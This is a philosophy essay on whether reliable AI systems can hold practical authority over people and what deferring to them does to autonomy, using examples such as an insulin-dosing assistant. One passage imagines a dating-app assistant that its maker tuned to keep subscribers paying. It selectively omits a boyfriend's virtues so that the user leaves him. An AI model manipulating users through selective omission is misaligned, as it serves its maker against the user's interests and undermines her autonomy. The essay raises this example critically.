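The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a woman whose foot is under a man's shoe. She can demand that he move, even if she knows no more than he does, and he has to answer to her if he doesn't. Darwall holds that authority over someone includes the standing to hold that person accountable, and that this standing can't come entirely from facts of another kind, such as who knows more. If one person knows better, others have reason to listen to her, but that alone doesn't put her in a position to demand anything of them. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) gives a full account of Darwall's view but rejects it.

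Darwall applies this to an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do better by treating the recording as a binding order. Yet if he goes back to sleep, the clock has no standing to hold him to account. Darwall thinks the same would be true if the owner hired a person to give the order, so the trouble isn't just that the clock is a machine.

*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes a second example, in which Darwall imagines that he has purely self-interested reasons to save for retirement. He stipulates that he would do best to follow a financial expert's directives, and to treat them as orders rather than as advice. By Raz's test the expert ought to have authority over him, but it seems clear that she has no right to his obedience.

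Similarly, if the woman in the insulin case injects the larger dose against the assistant's directive and wakes up ill, she may have been foolish, but it would be odd for the assistant to demand an apology.

Surprisingly, Raz agrees with Darwall that the expert has only epistemic authority, as McBride reports. Once she has named a fund and Darwall believes her, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, so she no longer meets the normal justification thesis. Raz concludes that an instruction doesn't meet the thesis if the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what is good to do. The instructions he has in mind that do meet it are ones that coordinate people or make a vague boundary precise.

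On this reply, a reliable AI would have much less authority than the service conception seemed to give it. The bedtime app that chooses which parent gives the injection could still have authority over the parents, but the assistant, which is only an expert on doses, could have none over the woman. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Raz's argument from track records, which was about sources that are more often right. And his reasoning covers only people who believe the expert. The woman's neighbour believes the assistant, so once the message appears he is as likely to be right as it is. The woman doesn't believe it on the 78 evenings in 1,000 when she disagrees and feels certain, and those are the evenings when she would gain by treating its message as binding. If this reasoning left the assistant any authority, it would be over people who don't believe it.

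Darwall thinks the examples work because the benefits of treating someone as an authority are the wrong kind of reason for concluding that she is one. Believing he had paid his debts might help a man sleep, but it wouldn't mean he had paid them. Star and Delmas point out that many moral philosophers, especially consequentialists, would dispute Darwall's explanation. Someone who thinks people have rights because respecting those rights does good will see nothing wrong with explaining authority the same way, so the examples are more persuasive than Darwall's explanation of them.

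### A source that is never wrong

Even an assistant that never made mistakes might lack authority. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right …*, imagines someone who is infallible about morality and always directs exactly what it requires. Everyone ought to do what this person directs, but in Himma's view only because morality already requires it. Likewise, if flawless software displays "give the insulin now", a nurse ought to give it because her patient needs it. If she refuses, she wrongs the patient but doesn't commit a second wrong by disobeying the software.

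This resembles the first half of Hurd's dilemma, that a correct command adds nothing. But Himma's claim is about duties, which he separates from claims about what is rational. Even if Hurd is right that it is never rational to treat a command as binding, he argues, it doesn't follow that no authority is morally legitimate. Conversely, a patient may be sensible to accept her doctor's word as final, but that doesn't give the doctor a right to rule her.

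Himma thinks people can often get the benefits of good directives by giving them great weight, and should do so when they can because it lets them keep their own judgment. He mentions patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' recommendations against the latest research. He makes exceptions for people who know they can't competently second-guess a source. The neighbour follows Himma's general rule and does just as well by taking the assistant's word as advice. The woman does worse that way and may be one of the exceptions. Himma could therefore tell her to treat the assistant's word as final and still deny that the assistant has any right to her obedience.

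Himma also imagines a country called Coercia, whose officials always enact exactly what people have most reason to do. They regard their subjects as an inferior race, never listen to them, and punish those who disobey. In a second country, Consentia, the elected officials are no wiser than anyone else, but they consult the citizens, who support them. The normal justification thesis implies that Coercia is legitimate, but it provides no support for Consentia. Himma finds both results unacceptable.

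The Coercia example is loaded, because racial contempt would count against any government. The infallible moral guide is a cleaner test, since nobody has any other reason to object to him. But Coercia, unlike the guide, illustrates that people can object to how someone rules them even when every ruling is correct.

### The chef and the doctor on the trail

In *The Role of Authority* (2011), Hershovitz traces authority to the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent. He argues that authority has no characteristic function, and that even if it had one, being able to perform it wouldn't be enough to give anyone authority. To justify a chef's authority, we have to justify the practice in which chefs have that role. A diner who cooks better than the chef still has no authority over the kitchen staff.

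The insulin assistant is in much the same position as the diner. Nobody has given it a role in the woman's life that includes issuing orders, and its accuracy doesn't create one. But people invent new roles, and a restaurant could put software in charge of which dishes its cooks prepare first. On Hershovitz's view, we would then have to ask whether that is a justifiable way to run a kitchen, and the software's accuracy would be one consideration among several. His argument therefore works better as an explanation of why an AI lacks authority now than as a reason to think it always will.

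Adams (2018), in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, begins with what people do when they give orders. A commander demands that someone else defer to her judgment, which places him below her and leaves him vulnerable if she is careless or means him harm. Adams argues that she has authority over him if and only if four conditions hold:

1. He already has a duty that is weighty enough to defeat his right to decide for himself.
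2. He is more likely to fulfil this duty by following her commands than by following his own judgment.
3. She understands and accepts the responsibility that comes with commanding him.
4. She is trustworthy enough, given how vulnerable he would become by deferring to her.

The second condition is essentially Raz's normal justification thesis. Adams illustrates all four conditions with two friends, one of them a doctor, who are hiking far from any phone signal when they find badly injured, unconscious hikers. Both have a duty to help. The doctor knows how, takes responsibility for her instructions and means well, so Adams thinks her friend must do what she says, whatever he thinks of the treatment. If she were mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, she would fail the fourth condition, because trustworthiness requires a commitment to the right reasons as well as competence. Her friend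 should in that case use her instructions only as information and check them as well as he can.

Adams mentions a common worry that Raz's theory would put people under the authority of reliable computers, personal trainers and cooking instructors. The first condition excludes most such cases, since people rarely have a duty to cook well. It normally excludes the insulin assistant too, because the woman's dose is largely her own business. On an evening when she is alone with her small child, though, she may have a duty to stay well, and the assistant easily meets the second condition. Its authority then depends largely on the third. Its designers could make it display "I accept full responsibility", but that wouldn't be enough, because Adams requires a commander to understand the burden deference places on other people and to take account of it when deciding whether to give an order.

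The clinic that provides the assistant might meet the third and fourth conditions if it tested the assistant, answered for its mistakes and let patients challenge its instructions. Adams thinks an institution can have authority as a whole and delegate it, so a particular official needn't be trustworthy if the system around him is. But any authority would belong to the clinic, and the message on the screen would count as one of the clinic's orders.

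The second condition has an odd consequence when people have an AI to consult. Suppose there are two possible treatments for the injured hikers. The friend would choose the right one 50 times in 100 and the doctor 80 times, while an app that works without a signal would recommend it 95 times. Without the app, the friend does better by following the doctor's orders, so she can have authority over him. With the app on his phone, he can be right 95 times by using his own judgment to trust it, and he would do worse by following her. She therefore loses her authority, but the app doesn't gain it, because it fails the third condition. Nobody on the trail can command anybody, although everyone ought to give the treatment that the app recommends. (The doctor could regain her authority by using the app herself, if she can tell better than her friend when it is wrong.)

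### Authority with nobody to answer to

Star and Delmas think Darwall and Raz both start from too narrow an idea of authority. They describe a client who has hired a life coach to improve his discipline. If the coach orders the client to get up at seven and the client stays in bed, we may not blame the client morally, but we can criticise him as imprudent. Star and Delmas think that is enough for the coach to have authority over him, and they see no reason why an alarm clock couldn't have it too.

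They suspect that people resist such examples because we seldom know what is best for another adult. They expect the resistance to disappear when the danger is obvious. For example, they regard a stranger's shouted warning that the ice is giving way as authoritative, even if the person standing on it owes him nothing.

On the minimalist conception, practical authority is simply normative authority over action, as epistemic authority is normative authority over belief. It need not involve a command. The fact that a person is in pain directs others to help her, so on this view that fact has authority over them too.

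By that standard the insulin assistant has authority over the woman, but so does the reading on her glucose meter. A concept that includes facts, advice and commands can't show whether an AI can do more than advise. Darwall could also agree that the person on the ice ought to heed the warning but deny that this is owed to the stranger.

Star and Delmas have a better case against Darwall's slogan that there are no pre-emptive reasons without the standing to hold someone accountable. If the woman commits herself in the morning to that evening's dose, she seems to have a reason to treat the question as closed, even though she answers to nobody if she reopens it. Darwall may be wrong that what the assistant tells her could never pre-empt her judgment, even if he is right that the assistant can't demand anything of her.

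Viehoff (2025), in *Authority and Control*, a draft essay, develops this possibility further. He defines authority as the power to control, by mere say-so, what another person ought to do. This kind of control is useful because it is cheap and precise. A head chef can have the fish poached instead of fried just by telling the cook, and can fit the change into the rest of the menu. In Viehoff's view, we normally justify someone's authority by showing that her control is valuable, and that the person she directs has an undefeated reason to help realise that value. Her directives needn't create moral duties or a duty to obey. (Viehoff has also written a published paper with Johann Frick on authority without a duty to obey.)

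Viehoff gives the example of a footballer in a league where little depends on the results. The player can be a brilliant individualist or a team player who does what the coach says, and his teammates aren't entitled to insist on either. While he is a team player, the coach's instruction to stay back settles what he ought to do, even if he rightly thinks he would be more useful in attack. But he can give up that role whenever he likes, so the coach's authority is optional. Viehoff thinks the same is true of Darwall's financial expert, if she has any authority at all. Her client doesn't have to aim for the highest return, and might prefer to avoid unethical companies or own a small part of his favourite football club.

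This describes the woman's situation well if she has chosen to manage her diabetes by letting the assistant decide. If it tells her to take the smaller dose, that settles what she ought to do tonight. The assistant would then be doing more than advising her, but only because she lets it, and she can end the arrangement tomorrow without wronging anyone.

Viehoff leaves open whether some goods are so important to almost everything people want to do that they could justify authority over competent adults who haven't chosen it. Health may be one such good, because poor health interferes with most plans. An insulin assistant may therefore have a better claim to authority than a financial adviser. But its control would have to be valuable beyond the doses it recommends, as it is for the woman but not for her neighbour. The navigation system that divides the stadium traffic has a stronger claim,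 because drivers benefit from it only if many of them follow its directions.

### Who is in charge, and who meant it

Viehoff treats whether someone's authority is morally objectionable as a further question. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about the power that AI gives some people over others, argues that substantive justification is not enough without proper authority and procedural legitimacy. Roughly, power that serves good ends must also be held by the right people and used in the right way. Even if a navigation company divided the traffic perfectly, drivers could still ask who put it in charge of the bridge and how they can object to its decisions. These questions are less pressing for an assistant that one person consults at home, but they would become urgent if an insurer refused to cover patients who overrode it.

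In their paper on relational norms, Earp and colleagues leave open whether authority requires moral responsibility. Adams's third condition implies that it does, but one of Viehoff's examples suggests otherwise. He describes an infant princess who has authority over an older servant, though she can't yet understand what it is to impose a duty on him. Viehoff uses her to show that a commander needn't intend to create duties, but she also isn't morally responsible for her orders. A defender of Adams could reply that the princess has authority only because the adults of the court back her and can answer for what she does. If so, she is a better model for software that a clinic takes responsibility for than for an AI acting alone.

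Rabanos and Spaić (2026) ask whether text produced without intention can be authoritative. Adams thinks a command works by getting the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention to bind him, which suggests that text without such an intention can't be a command. But when an official stamps an order by accident, Adams thinks the relevant intention belongs to the institution and depends on its rules. By the same reasoning, a legislature's vote to enact a statute drafted by a language model would supply the intention. A chatbot's reply to a single user is different because usually no institution adopts it as an order.

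Himma (2024) argues in *The Nature of Authority* that only beings who are aware of themselves and of others, and who can communicate, can have authority or be under it. An AI system may not meet this condition even with institutional backing. In his view, dogs have these capacities, though they would fail some of his other conditions, while plants and boxes have none of them. We can't tell whether an AI system has these capacities by counting how often it is right, because that is a question about its mind.

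### Following an AI that cannot command

Someone can deny on these grounds that a reliable AI has authority without accepting Wolff's argument or Hurd's. Adams thinks the doctor on the trail can give her friend a duty to follow her orders, which both Wolff and Hurd would deny. The objection to AI is that it lacks something the doctor has, so the position is easier to accept for people who believe in the authority of doctors or courts. It is also less permanent, because Hershovitz and Adams would have to reconsider if an AI acquired a suitable role or could accept responsibility for its orders, whereas Wolff and Hurd would object to obeying any commander.

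The position also leaves open how often people should follow an AI's recommendations. As Adams says, it is often rational to defer to someone who has no standing to demand it. The woman could inject the assistant's dose on all 1,000 evenings without being under its authority on any of them. Whether that would be wise depends on how well she can recognise its mistakes, which Darwall's argument about standing doesn't cover. If she takes the larger dose tonight because she trusts her own calculation, she is taking an unwise risk with her health, but she isn't disobeying anyone.

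## Moral autonomy, personal autonomy and which of them obedience threatens

Even if an AI has no standing to give orders, a person may have good reason to keep some decisions for herself. Wolff and Raz both call this reason autonomy, but they mean different things by it.

Wolff means moral autonomy, the duty to judge for oneself what one ought to do. Personal autonomy is a good that some lives have more of than others. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains the version that Raz defends in *The Morality of Freedom*. An autonomous person is "part author of his own life", so his life depends partly on what he chose and on what he could have chosen instead. Raz describes moral autonomy as "only very indirectly related" to this ideal, in a passage that *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* quotes.

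According to Waldron's *Moral Autonomy and Personal Autonomy* (2005), personal autonomy is about a person's own interests, including which of her desires she follows, while moral autonomy is about how her pursuit of her ends fits with other people's pursuit of theirs. Waldron thinks the overlaps between them deserve attention, and both seem to require self-control and some ability to reason about what to do.

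A duty to judge for oneself applies to each act, so on Wolff's view a person neglects it every time she obeys. Raz is mainly concerned with whole lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) draws a similar distinction using addicted smokers, who may be autonomous people in general but not where cigarettes are concerned. By Raz's standard, someone who obeys one order about a small matter loses almost no autonomy. She loses much more if she obeys an order that will shape the next thirty years of her life, or if she obeys so many small ones that she decides little of her day for herself.

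### Losing one without the other

Raz thinks personal autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the need for adequate options with two imaginary people. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole he will never leave, and can choose only trivial things such as when to sleep. The Hounded Woman shares an island with a dangerous animal and can think of nothing but how to stay alive. Neither has much say in what their life is like. But the Man in the Pit could still decide what he ought to do without deferring to anybody, so he could keep his moral autonomy.

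Conversely, a man may choose his work, his wife and his city with great care but accept his church's ruling on every moral question without thinking about it. He has largely made his own life, within the limits the church sets, but Wolff would say that he has forfeited his autonomy.

Manipulation is the more important case for AI. Suppose the maker of a dating app adjusts its assistant so that subscribers stay single and keep paying. A woman asks the assistant about her new boyfriend, and it lists his faults accurately but leaves out his virtues. She thinks it over and leaves him. She obeyed nobody and weighed the advice herself, so she seems to have done what Wolff asks. By Raz's standard, the company has still invaded her personal autonomy, although it removed none of her options. A rule that AI systems may only advise would therefore do little to protect personal autonomy, because advice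 can manipulate people at least as well as commands can.

### When deciding for oneself matters more

In 2006, Raz added a limit to his normal justification thesis, which he calls the independence condition. Under this condition, even a far better judge has no authority over a person in matters where deciding for herself is more important to her than deciding correctly.

The condition leaves open which matters these are, and importance alone does not identify them. A dose of insulin is extremely important, but hardly anyone would mind if a reliable source chose it. Raz's own account of adequate options includes both choices with long and pervasive consequences, such as a career, and trivial ones, such as when to comb one's hair.

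A better test is whether the result would be just as good if somebody else had chosen it. The right dose of a drug lowers a woman's blood sugar by the same amount whoever picked it. Marriage is different, because a man who learned that his wife had accepted him because her software told her to could reasonably feel that her acceptance meant less than he had thought.

Some choices also have no correct answer for an adviser to find. George (1991), in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, explains that Raz recognises many worthwhile ways of life that exclude one another and that nobody can completely rank. George's example is marriage and a life of religious celibacy. If medicine and music are like this for a particular student, an AI can't be right 95 times in 100 about which she should choose. It can still be right about what each would pay, or about her chances of joining an orchestra.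 Raz also thinks people create some of their reasons as they make their lives. After five years of practising the violin, the student has reasons to carry on that she didn't have when she started. (*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds him unclear about what kind of reasons these are.)

The answer may also vary between societies. Burra reports that Raz thinks making certain choices can acquire symbolic meaning, and that the right to vote, for example, may mean more in one country than in another. Where parents usually choose their children's spouses and couples expect affection to come later, choosing a husband may be a smaller part of living one's own life. This is slightly worrying, because if people got used to letting AI systems choose their careers, choosing a career unaided might come to matter less, and the condition would do less to limit the AI's authority.

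### Whether the stakes change the answer

The independence condition depends on whether choosing well matters more than choosing for oneself, so higher stakes can change whether it is met. An amateur climber might prefer to find her own way up a mountain on a clear day. A guide would choose a better route, but finding the way is part of why she climbs, and a mistake would only delay her by an hour. If a storm is coming and the guide tells her to turn back, she should turn back. Getting down alive matters more than choosing how, and it leaves her free to choose her next climb.

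Higher stakes strengthen the case for deferring to an expert when the danger has little to do with what the person values in making the choice, as with the storm. When a woman chooses a husband, the stakes are high because the decision shapes her whole life. This strengthens the case for deferring to an expert, since she may have to live with a bad choice for decades, but it also strengthens the case for choosing for herself.

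Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. This is consistent with letting people make their own mistakes if the condition that lets them do so mainly protects choices among worthwhile options, including those that turn out second best. A woman choosing between two kind men should then decide for herself, even if an AI could predict better which marriage would be happier. But if one of the men is violent, and that makes marrying him a bad option in Raz's sense, choosing him for herself would have no value to protect, so an AI that reliably recognised violent men might have authority to tell her not to marry him. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's claims about bad options are too strong. If so, her choice may have some value even here, though she would still be very unwise to ignore the warning.

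### Four decisions with the same AI

Suppose one AI is as reliable on every question with a right answer as the assistant is on insulin. The table is based on the narrower reading of Wolff's duty, which covers only moral questions. On the broader reading, which also covers technical questions, a user who obeys loses some moral autonomy in all four cases, though Wolff's remarks about his doctor show that he thinks this is sometimes reasonable.

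| Decision | Autonomy mainly at stake | Wolff, read narrowly | Raz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose | Little of either | She may trust its predictions, but should judge which risks to accept | It can have authority |
| Driving route | Usually neither | No objection unless the route affects others | It can have authority |
| Marriage or career | Personal | Little objection if neither option is wrong | It has no authority |
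| A dying parent's treatment | Her moral autonomy and the parent's personal autonomy | She must judge for herself | It depends on what the parent wanted |

The woman with diabetes may gain personal autonomy by following the assistant's advice on her insulin dose. Someone who has to think about her blood sugar all day is a little like the Hounded Woman, and each dose she doesn't have to work out leaves her more time and attention for things she cares about. In exchange, she gives up her own judgment about the dose. This fits Gur's conclusion that even if Raz's theory answers Wolff, it does so by letting one aspect of a person's autonomy give way to another, so some tension between authority and autonomy remains. Raz can accept that exchange, provided he drops his later view that experts have only epistemic authority.

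**The driving route.** People rarely express themselves through their choice of driving route. If a driver loves the coast road, the fastest route isn't the best one for her, and an assistant that ignores her preference gives her a wrong answer. Wolff's narrower duty applies only when the route affects somebody else, for example by sending heavy traffic past a school as children are leaving. She should then ask herself whether saving three minutes is worth it.

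A woman can train as a nurse or join her brother's restaurant, and neither choice would be wrong. On the narrower reading, Wolff has little reason to object if she lets the AI choose, as long as she judges for herself what she owes her brother. This is surprising because Wolff's argument is usually considered the most hostile to obedience, and many people would find obedience most disturbing in a case like this. That reaction fits better with Raz's theory, on which the AI has no authority over her career, however well it understands her.

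But the independence condition limits authority, and the woman could hand over her career without accepting any. If she always does what the AI advises on large questions, because of its record, she will end up in the same job as if she had obeyed it. What matters on Raz's view is that her choices make her life what it is, and advice she never questions seems to threaten this about as much as orders would. (She might also deliberately choose to live by its directions, which raises separate questions about consent.)

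A man is unconscious on a ventilator, and his daughter has to decide with his doctors whether to continue treatment. The AI has his medical notes and twenty years of his letters, and it recommends stopping. On the narrower reading of Wolff, she can accept its estimate of his chances of recovery, but she has to judge for herself whether those chances are good enough to keep him alive, because that is a moral question about what she owes him.

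Raz's theory may give the AI more influence over this decision than over her career. The decision concerns her father's life, so she should mainly try to do what he would have wanted. If the AI predicts this better than she does, her wish to decide for herself seems a poor reason to risk getting it wrong. However, he may have wanted his daughter to decide, and not just for someone to guess his wishes correctly. In that case, her decision would be part of what he chose for the end of his life, and the AI should only advise her.

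The AI's record is also weaker evidence in this case. A blood sugar reading shows within hours whether a dose was right. Researchers can test predictions of survival, and they can test predictions of patients' wishes by asking patients who can still answer. But no later event will show the daughter whether stopping the ventilator was right, so nobody could have compiled a record of how often the AI is right about such decisions.

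### What people hand over to Claude

Researchers have begun to study which decisions people leave to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read, rate and summarise the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a forgiving standard with only four levels.

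Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. A user's value judgments are at risk when she leaves moral questions to Claude, and a severe case might be someone who says she trusts only its ethical guidance. Her actions are at risk when she leaves value-laden decisions to Claude, and in severe cases she does so in many areas of her life.

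These two categories only roughly match moral and personal autonomy, because the study's standard is whether people stay true to their own values, which is closer to Raz's concern than to Wolff's. If Claude gave a user the moral verdict she would have reached alone, she would stay true to her values, but Wolff would still say that she should have reached it herself.

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare, with each of the three kinds appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential varied by topic. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on healthcare and wellness, and under 1% on software development. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, which count only value-laden decisions. A programmer who lets Claude make every technical choice isn't counted as disempowered. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues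 say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill but isn't disempowered. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that people hand over the very decisions Raz would want them to keep.

In the summaries, many users asked Claude to judge the people in their lives, for instance whether a partner was manipulative, and they seldom disagreed with its answer. Others asked for complete messages to send to partners and relatives. Some sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs in about one conversation in 5,500 that a user had acted against her own values in this way. That is probably an underestimate, since few people go back to tell a chatbot that they regret what they did.

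Few of these users obeyed Claude in Wolff's sense. When Claude took over someone's decisions, it wrote a script or made a choice for them more often than it gave a direct command. Some users treated it as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor. Some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday things, though at least some of that was role-play.

Users also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may show a weakness in training AI systems on short-term preferences, or that many people want to defer. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. A user may rate a message highly because it is well written and learn only a day later how it affected her relationship.

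A more extreme example is the "Claude boys", teenagers who supposedly do whatever Claude tells them. They are discussed in an essay by the Cosmos Institute, an organisation concerned with AI and human autonomy, but they seem to have been a joke. A reader commented that the story began as a meme on X, and the institute updated the essay to say so. One commenter says they made the screenshot behind the story by editing a Reddit post about "coin boys", who let a coin decide for them.

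The joke is still useful as a thought experiment. The Claude boys would get much better answers than the coin boys, and would probably be healthier and get lost less often. But the independence condition implies that on matters such as friendship and work, better answers don't make up for giving up the choice, so both groups would have lost much the same thing there.

Some real conversations come close. In the study's summary of severe dependence, users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even asking whether to shower or eat first. The summary includes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone". Someone in that state loses very little personal autonomy by letting Claude decide the order of her morning, and she may gain some if doing so gets her out of the house. It is more worrying if she also asks Claude whether to leave her husband.

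## Choosing to defer to an AI

Some people decide to do whatever an AI tells them, rather than drifting into it. Suppose the woman with diabetes compares the assistant's doses with her own for a month, reads the clinic's test results, talks to her doctor, and then decides to inject whatever dose the assistant names. When she takes the smaller dose tonight, against her own calculation, she is acting on a decision she made with care. It seems odd to say that she has given up her autonomy, and even odder to say that she would have kept it by trusting her own arithmetic every night without ever asking how good it was.

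Ani (2014), in *Responding to Robert Wolff's In Defense of Anarchism*, similarly argues that autonomy and the state's authority stop conflicting when people obey out of their own moral and practical convictions. This is a reply to Wolff but not to Hurd, since planning to do something irrational doesn't make it rational.

### Dworkin's account of autonomy

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers a theory that supports this reply in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and motives, and to accept them or try to change them. A man who often shouts at his children and wishes he were calmer exercises this capacity when he thinks about his temper and decides what to do about it. By the same standard, whether the woman accepts her policy of following the assistant when she reflects on it matters more than who chose tonight's dose.

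Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, sets out two conditions from an earlier version of Dworkin's account. A person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after thinking critically about them, which Dworkin calls authenticity. She must also have procedural independence, meaning that nothing has influenced her reflection in a way that makes it alien to her. Vice thinks that some people could meet both conditions and still not be autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin had dropped the requirement of identification by 1988. He instead required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. On this later view, a user who follows her assistant grudgingly may still be autonomous, but she is not if she can no longer ask whether she wants to live this way, even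 if she is content.

Wolff argues that choosing to forfeit autonomy is still forfeiting it. He doesn't deny that people can agree to majority rule, but he regards the result as a kind of voluntary slavery. The Mises Institute's *Robert Paul Wolff on Anarchism* reports his further point that, if people may promise obedience at all, they have no general reason to promise it to a democracy rather than to any other kind of government. By the same reasoning, they could promise it to a king, or to an AI that is wrong half the time.

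Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dworkin, like Raz, treats it as a feature of a person over time. The woman could therefore be autonomous in his sense and still neglect Wolff's duty this evening. But it isn't obvious that she has lost anything by deferring to an AI. If she can take her decision back, it is more like resolving not to drink for a month, which leaves a person governing himself as much as before. If she can't, it is more like giving away a house, which the giver no longer has, however freely he gave it.

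### Ulysses and his crew

Shapiro's argument about binding commitments starts from the story of Ulysses, and Dworkin uses the same story to distinguish freedom from autonomy. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. The ropes took away his freedom to move but kept him to the course he had chosen when he could think clearly.

The woman's policy looks similar, especially if she is often tired by the evening, but she commits herself to a dose that the assistant hasn't yet named. Ulysses knew he was committing himself to sail straight past the Sirens, and his crew only carried out his plan. His case would be closer to hers if he had told the crew to steer wherever the goddess Circe directed. In Homer's story, Ulysses did take expert advice, since Circe suggested the ropes, but he heard the whole plan before he adopted it.

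Self-binding therefore supports deference less directly than it first appears. It shows that an autonomous person can stop herself from changing her mind for a while, but not that she can let somebody else decide later what she has committed to do.

### Promises with a blank in them

People also bind themselves when they make promises. A man who has promised to help a friend move house ought to go even if he thinks on the day that he has better things to do. Simmons points out that such a promise gives the friend some authority to demand the help. If Wolff's principle forbids people to bind themselves to another person's will, it seems to forbid ordinary promises, and a principle that does that is probably mistaken.

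Ward defends Wolff against two versions of this objection. Baugh argues that Wolff's autonomous person would break any promise that no longer suited her goals, so nobody could rely on her word. Ward replies that Wolff keeps Kant's test of consistency, which rules this out. For example, a teacher is free to spend Monday napping or helping his students prepare for an exam, but once he has agreed to help them, he can't nap just because he would now rather nap.

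Ward answers Simmons with an idea from Jeffrey Reiman, another of Wolff's critics. Reiman compares some commitments to a wild card, because somebody else decides later what they require. Ward thinks a person who promises to meet a friend can set limits on that promise, while a promise to obey the state is a wild card because it covers future laws as well as current ones.

Critics reply that people promise to obey only a limited government. But the government usually decides where the limits are. The Mises Institute quotes an example from Wolff, in which the law lets people refuse military service on grounds of conscience, but the state decides what counts as a conscientious objection.

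Ward concludes that a promise to obey the state is void from the start. This is a doubtful reading of Wolff, who accepts that such a promise binds people, though they lose their autonomy. Ward's conclusion also leaves some awkward cases between friends. Ward mentions the promise "I promise to let you decide what we do tomorrow evening". Taken literally, this is a wild card, but both friends understand that it doesn't cover robbing a bank.

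The limits of a commitment to an AI may be set by the person who makes the commitment or by the company that makes the AI. If a woman promises her doctor to take whichever of two doses the assistant names, she has set the limits herself and knows both possibilities. But if she promises to follow its health advice through every future update, the company can change what she has agreed to. One update could add directions about her diet, and another could add directions about when she goes to bed.

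A person can adopt a policy of following an AI assistant without promising to follow it. The policy binds her less than a promise would, because she can drop it without letting anyone down. If limited promises are compatible with autonomy, a limited policy of deference should be too.

### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, although he generally opposes interfering with choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. He opposes such interference out of respect for people's liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up every later use of his liberty in a single act, so respect for liberty can't be a reason to uphold the sale. Mill writes that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". He does accept that life constantly requires people to agree to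 particular limits on their freedom.

A slavery contract undoes the freedom used to make it because the man agrees to everything, for life, and somebody else decides whether he will ever be released. Being unable to change his mind for a time isn't enough to explain the loss. A patient under general anaesthetic can't change her mind either, and for three hours she is more helpless than most slaves, but she has agreed to only one operation and wakes up as free as before and perhaps healthier.

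A person can come close to this without a contract. A user might let an AI run his whole day and, though he could delete it whenever he liked, never think of doing so unless the AI suggested it. He would still have the right to leave, but it would be of little use to him.

### Four conditions

These cases suggest that a choice to defer answers Wolff if it meets four conditions:

1. The person knows what she is choosing.
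2. The choice is limited in scope, and she sets the limits.
3. She can revise it.
4. Her grounds for revising it don't come wholly from the source she defers to.

She has to be informed because otherwise the policy doesn't express her own judgment of the source. The limits keep her from committing to do whatever the assistant says, and the power to revise her commitment distinguishes her from Mill's example of a person who sells himself into slavery. The last condition applies Dworkin's idea of procedural independence. If the assistant shapes all her thinking about whether to keep following it, her approval is partly a product of its influence.

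The woman with diabetes can meet all four, though it takes some care. She knows how often she and the assistant are each right. But to be properly informed, she also needs to know roughly when the assistant fails, for instance whether most of its mistakes come on evenings when she is ill.

She can limit the policy to insulin, to evenings when she has no fever and to the software version the clinic has tested. She can end it any morning, even if she adopts a rule against reconsidering between dinner and bedtime, since she would be bound for only a few hours, like the patient under anaesthetic. She can also revise it using evidence the assistant doesn't control, including the readings on her own meter and the clinic's tests.

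Wolff could still insist that she neglects her duty because she didn't settle tonight's dose herself. But he would have to explain why this matters when she has examined the source, set the limits and kept the power to stop. His remarks about his doctor suggest that the duty of autonomy is weighty but not absolute. If so, any neglect here seems to count for little against 25 more correct doses in every 100.

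The same conditions count against deciding to follow an AI on everything. The user can hardly know how reliable it is about marriage or friendship, and he would be setting no limits on his deference.

### Asking the assistant whether to trust it

The fourth condition is harder to meet when people ask an AI about itself. Suppose the company updates the assistant and the woman then notices more high readings than usual. She asks it whether to keep following its dosing advice. It replies that her readings are within normal variation and recommends that she carry on. If she accepts this because of its record, she is relying on the trust she meant to question.

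The reply is also weak evidence that the assistant is sound. Suppose one update in ten damages the assistant, a sound assistant always tells her to carry on using it, and a damaged one does so nine times in ten. In 100 such cases, 90 sound assistants and 9 damaged ones would give this reply. Hearing it lowers the chance of damage only from 10% to about 9%.

Her meter is much more informative. If a damaged assistant gets 60% of doses right, she can expect it to be right on about 12 of the next 20 evenings, while a sound one would be right on about 19. (She should do this with her doctor, and stop early if the readings are dangerous.)

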